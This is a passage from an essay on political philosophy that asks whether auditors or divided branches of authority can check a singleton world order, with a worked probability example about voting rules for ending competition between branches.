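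Independent auditors might catch some of these errors. They would need their own sources of information, secure jobs, permission to publish, different blind spots from the overseer's, and enough ability to understand what the overseer is doing. In a podcast episode hosted by Qureshi (2026), a guest recommends giving several branches of government access to the best AI systems. But if the auditors find that children should start school at six, somebody has to change the rule. Auditors whom the singleton can ignore are only advisers, while auditors who can overrule it hold part of the highest authority themselves.

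### Whether a divided singleton is still a singleton

*Liberalism Forever* (2026) argues that choosing the right institutions may matter more for the future than imagining the best end states. One such choice would be to divide the highest authority permanently, so that no single part could end internal competition.

A world order can divide its powers and still be a singleton. A world republic whose assembly, court and security force checked one another would still be a singleton, because together they could ban an arms race. But the division of powers would not be irrevocable if those bodies could also agree to abolish it.

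The division would be harder to undo if each branch had its own weapons and revenue and could resist the others. The branches would then discipline each other almost as outside rivals would, but they would be rival powers and could start an arms race of their own. Alternatively, a body whose only power was to stop dangerous weapons everywhere could prevent the worst races and leave the rest of the world to compete. By Bostrom's definition it would probably not be a singleton, because it could not control taxation or territory.

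A republic could come closer to keeping competition while preventing destructive races by using different voting rules for different decisions. Any one of three branches could block a dangerous weapon, but all three would have to agree before closing a protected community or ending a contest between regions. Suppose each branch has a 10 per cent chance per century of wanting to end internal competition. If only one particular branch had to agree, competition would have about a 65 per cent chance of ending within a thousand years. If all three had to agree and they decided independently, the chance would be about 1 per cent. If the three always wanted the same thing, it would be about 65 per cent again.

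These rules would also protect harmful contests, such as a race between regions to cut safety inspections, because one branch could keep them going.
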